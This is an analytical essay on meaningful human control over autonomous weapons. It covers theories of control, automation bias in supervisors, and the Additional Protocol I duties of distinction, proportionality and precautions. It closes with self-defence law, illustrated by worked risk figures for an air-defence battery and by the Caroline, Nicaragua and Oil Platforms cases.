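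A ship's gun that fires at fast, low objects responds to speed and only indirectly to reasons. Over an empty sea in wartime, speed usually goes together with a good reason to fire, but the gun would track reasons much worse beside an airfield. The same gun can therefore be under meaningful human control in one place and not in another. Tracking can also fail at sea, as when USS *Jarrett*'s gun fired at a cloud of chaff and could not take account of the battleship behind it. Tracing is easier to satisfy if the captain who activates the gun knows its limits.

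A weapon can meet one of the two conditions without the other. A landmine meets the tracing condition if the person who lays it understands that it will kill a child as readily as a soldier, but it fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the difference. Conversely, a drone's image-recognition software might reliably spare ambulances although neither its designers nor its users understand its limits. The drone would track an important reason, but it would fail the tracing condition because nobody could properly answer for its failures.

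A crew fired the Patriot missile that hit the British Tornado, yet both conditions for human control, tracking and tracing, were in doubt. Tracking was in doubt because the system did not respond to the best reason for holding fire, that the aircraft was friendly. Tracing is doubtful because the engineers knew the software's criteria and the commanders knew which weapons Iraq had, but apparently no one combined this knowledge.

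On this theory, a person who approves or supervises an engagement matters only to the extent that they improve tracking or tracing. One advantage of the theory is that it explains why pressing a button when a bulb lights up is not control. But it is also less restrictive than many campaigners would like, because a pre-authorised weapon could in principle satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. The theory does not settle how reliably a system must track reasons, or what to do when reasonable people disagree about which reasons are relevant.

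### Control spread across military planning

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who has studied military targeting, argues that human control is spread across the whole targeting process, and that much of this debate overlooks this. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may see only cloud below. Other people have already identified the target, checked that it is lawful, estimated the civilian harm and chosen the bomb. The pilot contributes only part of the control, so a rule that covers only the person who releases the weapon would miss most of the human judgement involved.

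This is a good description of a planned air strike. The Dutch government uses similar reasoning, which it calls the "wider loop", to draw the broad conclusion that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that this works only for targets whose existence and position the planners know. If a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, the planners have not assessed what it will hit. The bomb in Ekelhof's example was aimed at a particular building, so her argument supports shared human control more strongly than it supports leaving the choice of target open.

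### A graded scheme

In a 2021 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. They require human control to prevent disasters when a weapon malfunctions, keep somebody criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They then adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | Where they would allow it |
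|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | Generally |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | Generally |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | Planned attacks on known targets; attacks on people or crewed objects where no civilians are present |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can abort | Purely defensive use against objects |
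| 5 | Selects and attacks | Nothing after activation | Hardly ever |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States would have to agree internationally on each exception, through a rule specifying the task, the place and the weapon's abilities. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for closer control. Phalanx and Iron Dome could qualify for level 4 when they shoot at missiles and rockets in a sufficiently predictable setting and an operator can override them.

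The scheme therefore accepts pre-authorised defensive fire but not pre-authorised fire in general. Amoroso and Tamburrini call the general case "boxed autonomy" when a person limits the weapon's area and time of operation but does nothing afterwards. They consider this insufficient unless the limits are so tight that the choice of target is reliably the operator's own. A salvo of missiles fired at one particular line of tanks meets this condition, even if the tanks are allocated among the missiles automatically.

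The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by an operator. It cannot loiter, so firing it without good reason to expect a target would waste it. Amoroso and Tamburrini still would not exempt this mode, because the missile selects the target. They point out that the mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had Brimstone modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

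If a treaty required states to agree on every exception, a new defence against fast missiles would be unlawful until other states accepted it, and a rival might refuse simply to keep its missiles effective. The treaty could instead exempt all defences that meet certain conditions, but governments would then decide for themselves whether their own weapons met them.

### Is setting the parameters enough?

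The argument that prior decisions can be enough runs roughly as follows:

1. A person controls a use of force if it depends on her decision and she can foresee its effects well enough to judge them.
2. By limiting the type of target, the area and the time, she can sometimes foresee the effects well enough in advance.
3. She does not also need to make a separate judgement about each target when the weapon fires.
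4. So setting the parameters is sometimes enough for control.

The opposing argument starts from the particular engagement:

1. A decision to use force requires a judgement about the particular target and its situation.
2. A person can make that judgement only if he is aware of both.
3. When he activates an autonomous weapon, he does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.
4. So setting the parameters is never enough, and a person must be aware of each target and able to hold fire.

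Those who think parameters can be enough deny that a person must judge each target separately. Horowitz and Scharre make this point with the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything he knows about it comes from sensors and computers, yet few people would say that he lacks control. The example shows that a person can have control without seeing the target, but not that he can do without information about the particular target, because the pilot has chosen one aircraft to shoot at.

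A better reply is that some targets are alike in every way that matters. Suppose six anti-ship missiles are approaching a frigate. Once the captain has decided to shoot down missiles like these, he has made a judgement about each of them, and thinking about the fourth one separately would add nothing.

Some opponents deny that foreseeing a weapon's effects is enough. In their view, which Boulanin and colleagues call process-driven, a person must reason about every use of force, partly because only a person can show mercy when the law would permit killing. Strictly applied, this would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack uncrewed military objects such as missiles and drones. Better sensors could not resolve the objection, because it isn't about accuracy.

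Other opponents accept that foresight could be enough but deny that commanders usually have it. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without the order. By this definition, a commander who switches on a ship's gun may control whether it fires at incoming missiles, but one who sends out a tank-hunting drone is unlikely to control whether it destroys only enemy tanks. In some similar situations there will be a tractor with an unusual silhouette, or a school beside the tank, and the commander knows too little about the area to rule them out.

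Amoroso and Tamburrini are sceptical of some experts' claim that better technology will solve this problem. They cite tests in which researchers tricked recognition software into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, so the tests are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail by accident. But they show that machines can make mistakes no human would make, and an enemy has good reason to look for such mistakes.

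The length of time a weapon operates affects how much control its commander has, even if the software never gets worse. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that something the commander did not foresee will make an engagement wrong. The risk is about 0.3% over ten minutes and about 18% over ten hours. Even if she made the same decision with the same care in both cases, she would have much less control over what happened during the ten hours.

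Setting parameters therefore seems to be enough when almost nothing a person could learn at the moment of firing would change a reasonable decision to fire. This is often true when the targets are missiles, but rarely when they are people, who may surrender or turn out to be wounded, or objects like bridges that civilians also use. The Red Cross takes a similar position in the treaty talks, where it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

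Tanks are the hard case. A tank is military by nature, so an autonomous weapon could attack it under the Red Cross proposal, but its crew may be climbing out to surrender. A commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks for an hour during a battle can reasonably treat surrender as unlikely, unless the enemy's army is collapsing and crews are abandoning their vehicles.

### Does a last-second veto help?

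Many proposals deal with such cases by adding a supervisor who can stop the weapon. This adds control only if the supervisor notices the wrong engagements, has time to stop them and doesn't stop too many of the right ones. Supervisors often fail, and the best-known cause psychologists have studied is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and neglect evidence against it.

Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy pilot, studied people who had to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent new targets. In work she reported in 2004, a computer gave participants different amounts of help, and those who relied on its recommendations chose less accurately when the recommendations were wrong. In an experiment published in 2007, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. Their performance and their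 awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy about 70% of the time. A veto over many weapons may therefore fail because the supervisor has too much to do, even if he does not trust the computer too much.

Hawley's work on Patriot, much of it from before 2010, supports the same conclusion with evidence from real crews. He studied training, tests and the 2003 shootings rather than running controlled experiments, so his work cannot measure how much of the problem was automation bias and how much was poor training. But it shows that the two can reinforce each other, since a crew that doesn't know how a system fails has little reason to question it.

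Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might make an officer rely too much on AI. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and soldiers tracking real aircraft may behave differently.

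Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in two experiments published in 2024. Participants briefly saw images, classified the people in them as enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images were hard to judge, which gave participants a reason to accept advice, but uncertainty is also common in war.

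These experiments used simpler or less reliable software than the best systems of 2026. Better software might make supervision worse, because people monitor a system less carefully the more reliable they think it is, according to research reported by Boulanin and colleagues.

Much of the recent debate has centred on Lavender, an Israeli database that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, journalists citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers reported that personnel approved some of its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejected the report's figures and said its systems assist human analysts. As The Cove notes, the dispute leaves open what a person in any army must check before approving a machine's recommendation. In its hypothetical example, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a target that an ally's model has proposed,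 and his legal adviser has 30.

Lavender recommended targets for people to approve, so those people were in the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that automation bias is worse for a supervisor on the loop, who can only override the machine's decisions. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the launch and still accepted the computer's classification.

People can also trust a machine too little. Boulanin and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew overlooked correct information from their own equipment. They also describe supervisors who suddenly have to take over and cannot regain an understanding of the situation in time. This happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious would not solve the problem, because they might then stop engagements that should go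 ahead.

A calculation with invented figures shows the trade-off between saving friendly aircraft and intercepting missiles. Suppose an air defence system carries out 1,000 engagements, 990 against missiles and 10 against friendly aircraft by mistake. A supervisor who sees only the computer's classification stops 3 of the 10 mistaken engagements, but he also stops 2% of the correct ones. He saves three aircraft and lets about 20 missiles through. Now suppose he has the same switch and the same number of seconds, but also a reliable list of friendly flights. If he stops 8 of the 10 mistaken engagements and only 0.2% of the correct ones, he saves eight aircraft and lets about two missiles through.

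A veto is therefore most useful when the supervisor has relevant information that the weapon lacks. An observer who can see refugees on the road has a good reason to stop a drone about to attack a tank beside them. A sailor who sees the same radar track the computer is using, and has five seconds to decide, usually has no basis for overruling it.

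## Distinction, proportionality and precautions when the judgement is made beforehand

Commanders in an armed conflict have legal duties before they attack, whichever theory of human control is right. Most of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons, so lawyers have to work out whether a person can fulfil these duties before anyone has seen the target.

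### Who must judge, and on what information

Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A sensor can often recognise a tank but much less easily establish that the tank broke down a week ago, far behind the front, and that destroying it would gain nothing.

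Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Its rule of proportionality in attack also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Proportionality in self-defence is a separate rule, and an attack can satisfy either rule while violating the other.

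These articles mostly restrict how people use weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) gives the example of the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq launched in 1991. Firing them at cities was unlawful, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, provided its user can keep it there. It would arguably need a time limit too, because few places stay empty of civilians. Wood (2025) also argues that the conditions of use matter rather than the technology. According to SIPRI (2023), states still disagree about whether unpredictability can be a reason to prohibit a weapon's design, partly because unpredictability depends so much on the setting.

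Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

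The phrase "plan or decide" covers many people. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reports that Switzerland and several other states complained during the negotiations that the wording could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. But most delegations wanted one rule for everybody, including a junior commander in close combat. An officer who writes the conditions for automatic fire and an officer who activates them can therefore both have duties under article 57. Jensen also includes people who develop and approve weapons, which seems doubtful, because an engineer who writes software years before a war isn't planning any particular attack.

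The law judges these people on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that if a commander reasonably expects an attack to kill five civilians and it unpredictably kills 15, the attack did not break the proportionality rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. But with a pre-authorised weapon, it is unclear whether the relevant time is when the weapon is activated or when it fires, because the information available at activation may be out of date by the time it fires.

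### Defensive fire is also an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting at an incoming missile is therefore an attack, and the people in charge of the battery have the same kind of duties as those who plan a bombing raid. These duties are usually easy to meet, because a missile is a military objective with nobody on board. But they still have to consider where the wreckage will fall and whether an airliner could match the target profile.

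A defensive purpose affects how the rules apply. An incoming attack may leave too little time for a second check to be feasible, and stopping a missile aimed at an air base is a large military advantage. A particular shot may be lawful for these reasons, but a commander who relies on them still needs grounds for believing that they apply.

The protocol's detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land. Customary law and a paragraph of article 57 largely govern a ship's gun that fires at an aircraft far out at sea. That paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea or in the air, which lawyers usually read as slightly less strict than the duty to do everything feasible. The difference is unlikely to help a captain who leaves automatic fire on beneath a busy air route.

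### One attack or many

The duties in article 57 apply to each "attack", so a commander needs to know how much force counts as one. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises a scale of definitions by the researcher Jonathan Kwik. In its example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if every shot counts separately, but eight if shots at the same target count together. The number could fall further if bursts fired at a small group count as one attack. The broadest definition combines all shots at targets that share a characteristic, or "signature".

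For an autonomous weapon, the signature could be the target profile. An order to destroy every radar in a district would then be one attack, and a single legal assessment would cover it. Article 36 (2016) shared Roff and Moyes's worry about expanding the concept of an attack in this way.

The main dispute is whether the attack is the activation of the weapon or each engagement that follows. If it is the activation, as Boulanin and colleagues argue, then before switching the weapon on, a person must assess everything it may do. That places the legal judgement at a moment when somebody is making a decision, but it could also let a commander use the benefits of some engagements to excuse the harm from others.

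Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy ten radar vehicles. Nine are in empty desert, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 20 patients. If the whole mission counts as one attack, the commander can weigh the 20 deaths against the loss of all ten radars. If each engagement counts as a separate attack, the commander must weigh them against the loss of the tenth alone, and that strike becomes much harder to justify.

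Assessing the whole mission has some legal support. When they joined the protocol, Britain and several other states declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Lawyers often illustrate this with a diversionary strike, which makes sense only as part of a larger operation. The ten radars are different, because sparing the tenth would not make the other nine strikes useless. Article 51 also forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. It would be odd if a commander could avoid that rule by describing the objectives in a target profile.

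Treating every engagement as an attack prevents this pooling, but then there may be nobody planning or deciding anything when the attack happens. Jensen answers that a machine may one day carry out the legal analysis itself. Alternatively, the authoriser's earlier decision could count as a decision about each engagement, but this is reasonable only if the authoriser had considered engagements of that kind.

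According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), users must assess beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. They must allow for relevant changes that they could reasonably foresee between activation and the strike. The commander with the ten radars would therefore have to exclude the one beside the clinic, however valuable the other nine were.

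This seems the best solution, because it keeps the judgement with a person without letting that person average the results. But "all possible strikes" is too strict if taken literally, since one can always imagine civilians arriving unexpectedly. The law does not hold artillery officers to that standard. The requirement is workable if it means every kind of strike that a competent commander would foresee, including unwelcome ones.

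### Cancelling an attack that nobody is watching

The same dispute affects the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. If the attack lasts from activation until the weapon is switched off, so does the duty, and a commander who learns that refugees have entered the area may have to stop a drone that is still searching. If each engagement is a separate attack, the duty might cover only the seconds between target selection and impact, because there would be no attack to cancel during the hours of searching.

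Even then, the commander could not ignore new information. Article 57 begins with a wider duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. *Principle of precautions*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), adds that operations with a higher risk to civilians generally require more care. A weapon searching an inhabited district would therefore require close attention even between engagements.

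The article does not specify to whom a mistake must "become apparent", so a commander might argue that he had no duty to cancel because he had no link to the weapon and did not learn of the mistake. Justice Holroyd reasoned similarly in *Ilott*, excusing the landowner because he had gone away. The duty of constant care answers this argument well, since a commander who arranges not to learn of mistakes has hardly taken constant care.

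But the law can't require every attacker to be able to cancel an attack after launch. Jensen accepts that soldiers cannot cancel some attacks, such as a shot from a field gun, and that the duty then ends with the launch. A defender of autonomous weapons could also cite the AGM-129A, an American cruise missile that Schmitt and Thurnher mention because its flight can take so long. Its range is up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours at the speed of an airliner. Much can change in that time, although the planners at least know where the missile is going and can check that place before launch.

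Jensen nevertheless writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to information from outside or from its own sensors. A drone without a radio link might satisfy this by breaking off when its camera detects a crowd, but its operators could not call it off if they learned that a hospital had moved into the target building. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, sets a more useful test, which is whether the people responsible have enough information about the attack and enough ability to change the weapon's behaviour as circumstances change. They need very little of either for a shell that lands within a minute. For a drone that searches for six hours, they need either a link or limits so tight that new information during the search would probably make no difference.

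### The case for thresholds set in advance

Proportionality is the hardest of these judgements to make beforehand, because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which are different kinds of things. Armed forces already have a systematic way to estimate civilian harm. The American method, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, takes account of a weapon's accuracy and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The estimate determines how senior the officer approving the strike must be, and that officer then decides whether the military advantage is worth the harm. Schmitt and Thurnher think a machine could make the estimate but is unlikely to assess military advantage robustly on its own any time soon.

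The military advantage of destroying the same target varies widely. A command post matters more early in a war than when the enemy is already collapsing, and a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. One proposed solution is for a commander or programmer to set beforehand a maximum level of expected civilian harm for each type of target. The weapon would hold fire if the expected harm exceeded that level.

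Such a threshold has to be either very conservative or adjustable. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. When a tank would not justify even one civilian casualty, the commander should not use a weapon with that fixed limit. If the weapon were adjustable, the commander could lower the limit before launch or later by radio. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect that future software could raise the limit by itself, for instance when it finds a concentration of tanks.

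Schmitt and Thurnher would treat doubt similarly, with a person deciding beforehand how much is too much. The protocol presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but they read this as forbidding an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. A weapon could compute the likelihood that its target is lawful, lowering the figure if the target is small enough to be a child and raising it if the target has just fired a missile.

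In this scheme, the commander makes the decisive legal judgement when he orders the weapon into battle. He has to know its physical limits and the values in its software. His decision generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon runs after the last human adjustment, because unexpected results become more likely. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a study of people's daily movements in the target area, which goes out of date as their routines change.

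Under this scheme, an attacker could not lawfully switch off a sensor that distinguishes civil from military aircraft if civil aircraft might be nearby. The attacker also could not use an autonomous weapon when a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, be just as likely to succeed and pose no significant risk to its operator. The same rule can also favour automation. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that if the autonomous weapon has the better sensors, banning it would leave civilians in more danger.

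### The case for judgement in the situation

Critics doubt that a number set in advance can replace a judgement about the case. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that proportionality involves more than balancing quantities and that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement it requires. Noel Sharkey has distinguished the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon that does least damage from the hard one of deciding whether the military gain is worth any civilian deaths at all. Software can help with the easy problem, but there is no agreed unit of measurement for the hard one. Sharkey also doubted that machines could supply the facts, writing in a passage that Schmitt and Thurnher quote that sensors could "just about tell us that something resembles a human".

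Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law does not require precision from people either. The Red Cross's commentary on the protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin" of judgement, and the test is whether their decision was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that a person sets the threshold, so the machine never has to solve Sharkey's hard problem. This answers the objection that a robot cannot reason about proportionality. Sharkey's remark about sensors is also out of date, since current software can recognise far more than a human shape, though a camera still cannot see who is inside a house.

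The reply is weaker against the objection that the situation may change. Suppose a commander allows one expected civilian death per tank while the tanks are advancing. Two hours later the tanks run out of fuel and their crews abandon them. Destroying an abandoned tank might gain almost nothing, so even one expected death could be excessive, but the weapon's limit still allows it. On Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, the commander could lower the limit by radio. If he has no link, he should have considered before launch how likely the enemy was to stop fighting.

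A limit for each engagement also doesn't limit the total harm. If the drone finds 20 tanks, a limit of one expected civilian death per tank would permit up to 20 in total, which the commander might not have accepted for the mission as a whole. He can also limit the number of engagements or the total expected harm. A limit of zero civilian deaths would be the most cautious, but it would protect only the civilians the sensor detected.

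The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes that users can assess all possible strikes beforehand, but only under strict constraints. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the judgement gets worse with time and in changeable surroundings. Both sides could therefore probably accept automatic fire at missiles over an empty sea. They still disagree about how much uncertainty a reasonable commander may tolerate, particularly on land.

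Jensen's position is further from the Red Cross's. He argues that article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that the aim should be the best possible application of the law rather than the best that humans can manage. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Article 36 (2015) took the opposite view in remarks to the treaty talks, arguing that machines calculate but do not make legal judgements, and that humans must apply the rules to each attack.

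Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, and the law can hold only people and states to them, although Jensen is right that the article never uses the words "human judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the treaty talks, records government experts' provisional agreement that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A commander could still rely on software that recognises targets better than he does, just as he relies on radar, but he would have to decide whether to trust it for the place and length of time in which it would be used.

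### A battery under an air route

An example with invented figures shows how much the place and the length of time can matter. A battery protects an air base by firing automatically at anything that matches its target profile. On average, 0.5 civil aircraft an hour cross its zone, and it misclassifies one in 1,000 of them as a missile and fires. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement is:

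P = 1 − e^(−a × m × t)

Here a is the number of civil aircraft per hour, m is the chance of misclassifying each one, and t is the number of hours the automatic mode is on. Over two hours, a × m × t is 0.001, and the chance of at least one misclassification is about 0.1%. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, it is 0.36, and the chance is about 30%. If the commander doubles the radius of the zone, its area quadruples, and two civil aircraft an hour might enter it instead of one every two hours.

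| Civil aircraft per hour | 2 hours | 24 hours | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original zone) | 0.1% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 2 (double the radius) | 0.4% | 4.7% | 76% |

The equipment and its error rate are the same throughout the table, so knowing that the system is 99.9% accurate is only part of what the commander needs to know. The rest depends on the zone and hours he chooses. Both choices are part of the legal judgement, because article 57 covers how an attacker uses a weapon as well as which weapon he uses. The GGE on LAWS's draft would have states restrict duration, area and the number of engagements for the same reason.

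The formula optimistically assumes that mistakes are independent. If the battery misreads one airline's transponders, it may misclassify the same flight every evening. An error rate from peacetime tests may also be too low for a war with jamming and damaged equipment. In January 2020, Iran left its airspace open while its air defences were on alert for an American attack. Within hours, one of its crews mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

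It is less obvious which rule a wrongful engagement would break. Proportionality usually concerns people near a military target, but here the battery would aim at the airliner itself. If every engagement is a separate attack, the main question is whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target. If the attack began when he activated the battery, he should expect occasional mistakes as part of the civilian harm it causes, so he also has to consider them under proportionality. The second view fits this example better, because he knows the error rate when he switches the battery on and can do nothing about it when a particular airliner appears.

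### What the battery is for

Proportionality compares the expected harm with the military advantage, which the formula leaves out, so a risk of 30% or 0.1% cannot be judged excessive or acceptable on its own. On a night when no attack is likely, two hours of automatic fire gain almost nothing, and even a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying an airliner is hard to justify. If the enemy is firing missiles at the base every few minutes, the same two hours might save dozens of aircraft and their crews.

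The size of the possible harm matters too. If each civil aircraft carries 100 people, the average number of deaths is 0.1 over two hours and 36 over 30 days. The two-hour average reflects a small chance that about 100 people would die and a much larger chance that no one would. The protocol does not explain whether "expected" harm means such an average or only what will probably happen, but a commander who ignored every risk below 50% would clearly be reading the term too narrowly.

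Even a large advantage over a month does not justify leaving the automatic mode on throughout. Suppose nearly all the raids come in ten hours that the base's radar network can predict. Automatic fire during those ten hours provides nearly all the benefit and carries a risk of about 0.5%, while nearly all the risk comes from the other 710 hours. A commander who can switch modes in time should require human approval during the other 710 hours, or close the airspace. If surprise attacks are common and his crew would have no time to switch, he has a much better case for longer automatic operation.

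### When someone announces an evacuation flight

Now suppose the commander had good reasons to authorise automatic fire for several days. On the second day, the civil authorities announce that an aircraft will evacuate 150 people through the zone the next afternoon. The original estimate does not cover this flight. The aircraft may fly low and descend steeply to avoid ground fire, and its transponder may be off. If the chance of misclassifying it is one in 20, the flight adds as much risk as 100 hours of ordinary traffic.

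The authoriser must first find out whether the aircraft could match the target profile. If so, he could exclude the aircraft's corridor from automatic fire for an hour, or require a person to approve every engagement there, instead of switching off the whole battery. He could also give the battery's crew the flight's route and timing. If none of this is feasible and the expected harm would be excessive, he must suspend automatic fire until the aircraft has left. He can ask the authorities to delay the flight, but he cannot assume that they have done so.

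The decision is harder if missiles arrive while the evacuation aircraft is in the zone. The enemy may have timed them to exploit the gap. The commander would have to compare the danger to the 150 passengers with the danger to everyone on the base. He might lawfully resume fire in directions away from the corridor. A threshold chosen the day before would be a poor guide, because whoever set it did not know about the flight.

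If the battery is out of contact, the announcement may reach headquarters without reaching the crew. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a similar weakness, with only an indirect radio link to its headquarters. Even if the authoriser could not pass on the warning, evacuation flights are foreseeable in a war near a city, and he could have made the authorisation expire every few hours unless headquarters renewed it.

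## Self-defence and automatic counter-action between states

The battery in the evacuation example was defending a base in a war that had already begun. In peacetime, a state must first show that it may use force at all. This is usually easy when a weapon only shoots down a missile that is about to hit a ship, since it doesn't matter who launched the missile. It is much harder when a system also strikes the launcher, because the state is then using force on someone else's territory, and its case depends on who attacked, whether the attack is still going on and how much force will stop it.

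### When a state may answer force with force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force between states. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state that uses this right must immediately report its actions to the Council. If a system struck automatically, officials would have to work out from its records what it had detected before they could explain why their country had used force.

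The best-known test of necessity is older than the Charter. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and attacked the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying the rebels. They burned the boat, and at least one American died in the attack. In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

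Webster also wanted proof that warning the people on board would have been impracticable or useless, that the attackers could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. These conditions depend on the alternatives available on a particular night, which nobody can fully know in advance. Automatic weapons respond when there is no time to deliberate, so they seem to fit Webster's earlier wording better than these conditions.

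Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted Webster's principle in 1842 but argued that Britain had met it. By his account, the expedition expected to find the *Caroline* at Navy Island, which was British territory. The officer in charge saw that the ship was at the American shore only when he came round the island, and he attacked anyway. The ship was still the right target, but reaching it now meant entering another country. An automatic weapon could have avoided this if its authoriser had confined it to British waters. The officer could have turned back but did not, so having a person on the spot does not guarantee that an attack will stay out of another country's territory either.

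States still disagree about whether they may use force in self-defence before an attack begins. Many accept it when an attack is imminent, while others hold that the UN Charter permits it only "if an armed attack occurs". The dispute hardly affects a system that fires at missiles already in the air, but it would matter a great deal for one that struck a launcher because satellite images showed crews fuelling a missile.

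### Necessity and proportionality in two court cases

The United States justified mining Nicaragua's ports, and its other operations against the country, as collective defence of El Salvador, where Nicaragua had allegedly armed rebels. The International Court of Justice rejected this justification by twelve votes to three in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). One reason was that the American measures took effect months after the rebels' main offensive had failed. The Court also distinguished an armed attack from a lesser use of force, such as a frontier incident. An automatic system would ignore this distinction if it struck back after any shot across a border, so its authoriser would have to set a minimum scale of attack. There is no agreed figure for that minimum, and the United States denies that there is a gap between a use of force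 and an armed attack.

The *Oil Platforms* case shows how much a state would have to establish before triggering an automatic response in self-defence. On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, in Kuwaiti waters. Three days later, American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms, which the United States said Iran had used for military purposes. In April 1988, the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine, and four days later American forces attacked more platforms.

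The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and that the United States had failed to do so for either incident. The United States had no fragments of the missile, its satellite pictures were unclear, and its main witness described the missile's path ten years later. Mines near the frigate had Iranian serial numbers, but both sides in the war were laying mines, so the Court found this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The Court also doubted that the missile could have been aimed specifically at an American ship, since it had allegedly flown more than 100 km.

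The United States believed that the missile came from the Fao peninsula, where Iran had captured three Iraqi missile sites in 1986. Even if better radar had traced the missile to the right launch site, identifying the attacker would still have required knowing which army held the site that day.

The Court wrote that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective", leaving no room for any "measure of discretion", so a government's honest belief that it had to strike is not enough. The judges noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, and that American forces had attacked one platform as a "target of opportunity" outside the original plan. Both facts suggested that destroying the platforms was not necessary.

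The Court thought the first American response might have been proportionate if it had been necessary. But the response to the mine was part of a larger operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates and other ships and aircraft, although the mine had not sunk the American ship or killed anyone. The Court compared the mining with the whole operation, not just the attacks on the platforms. If an automatic system made twenty small strikes in reply to one attack, the same reasoning would mean judging the strikes together.

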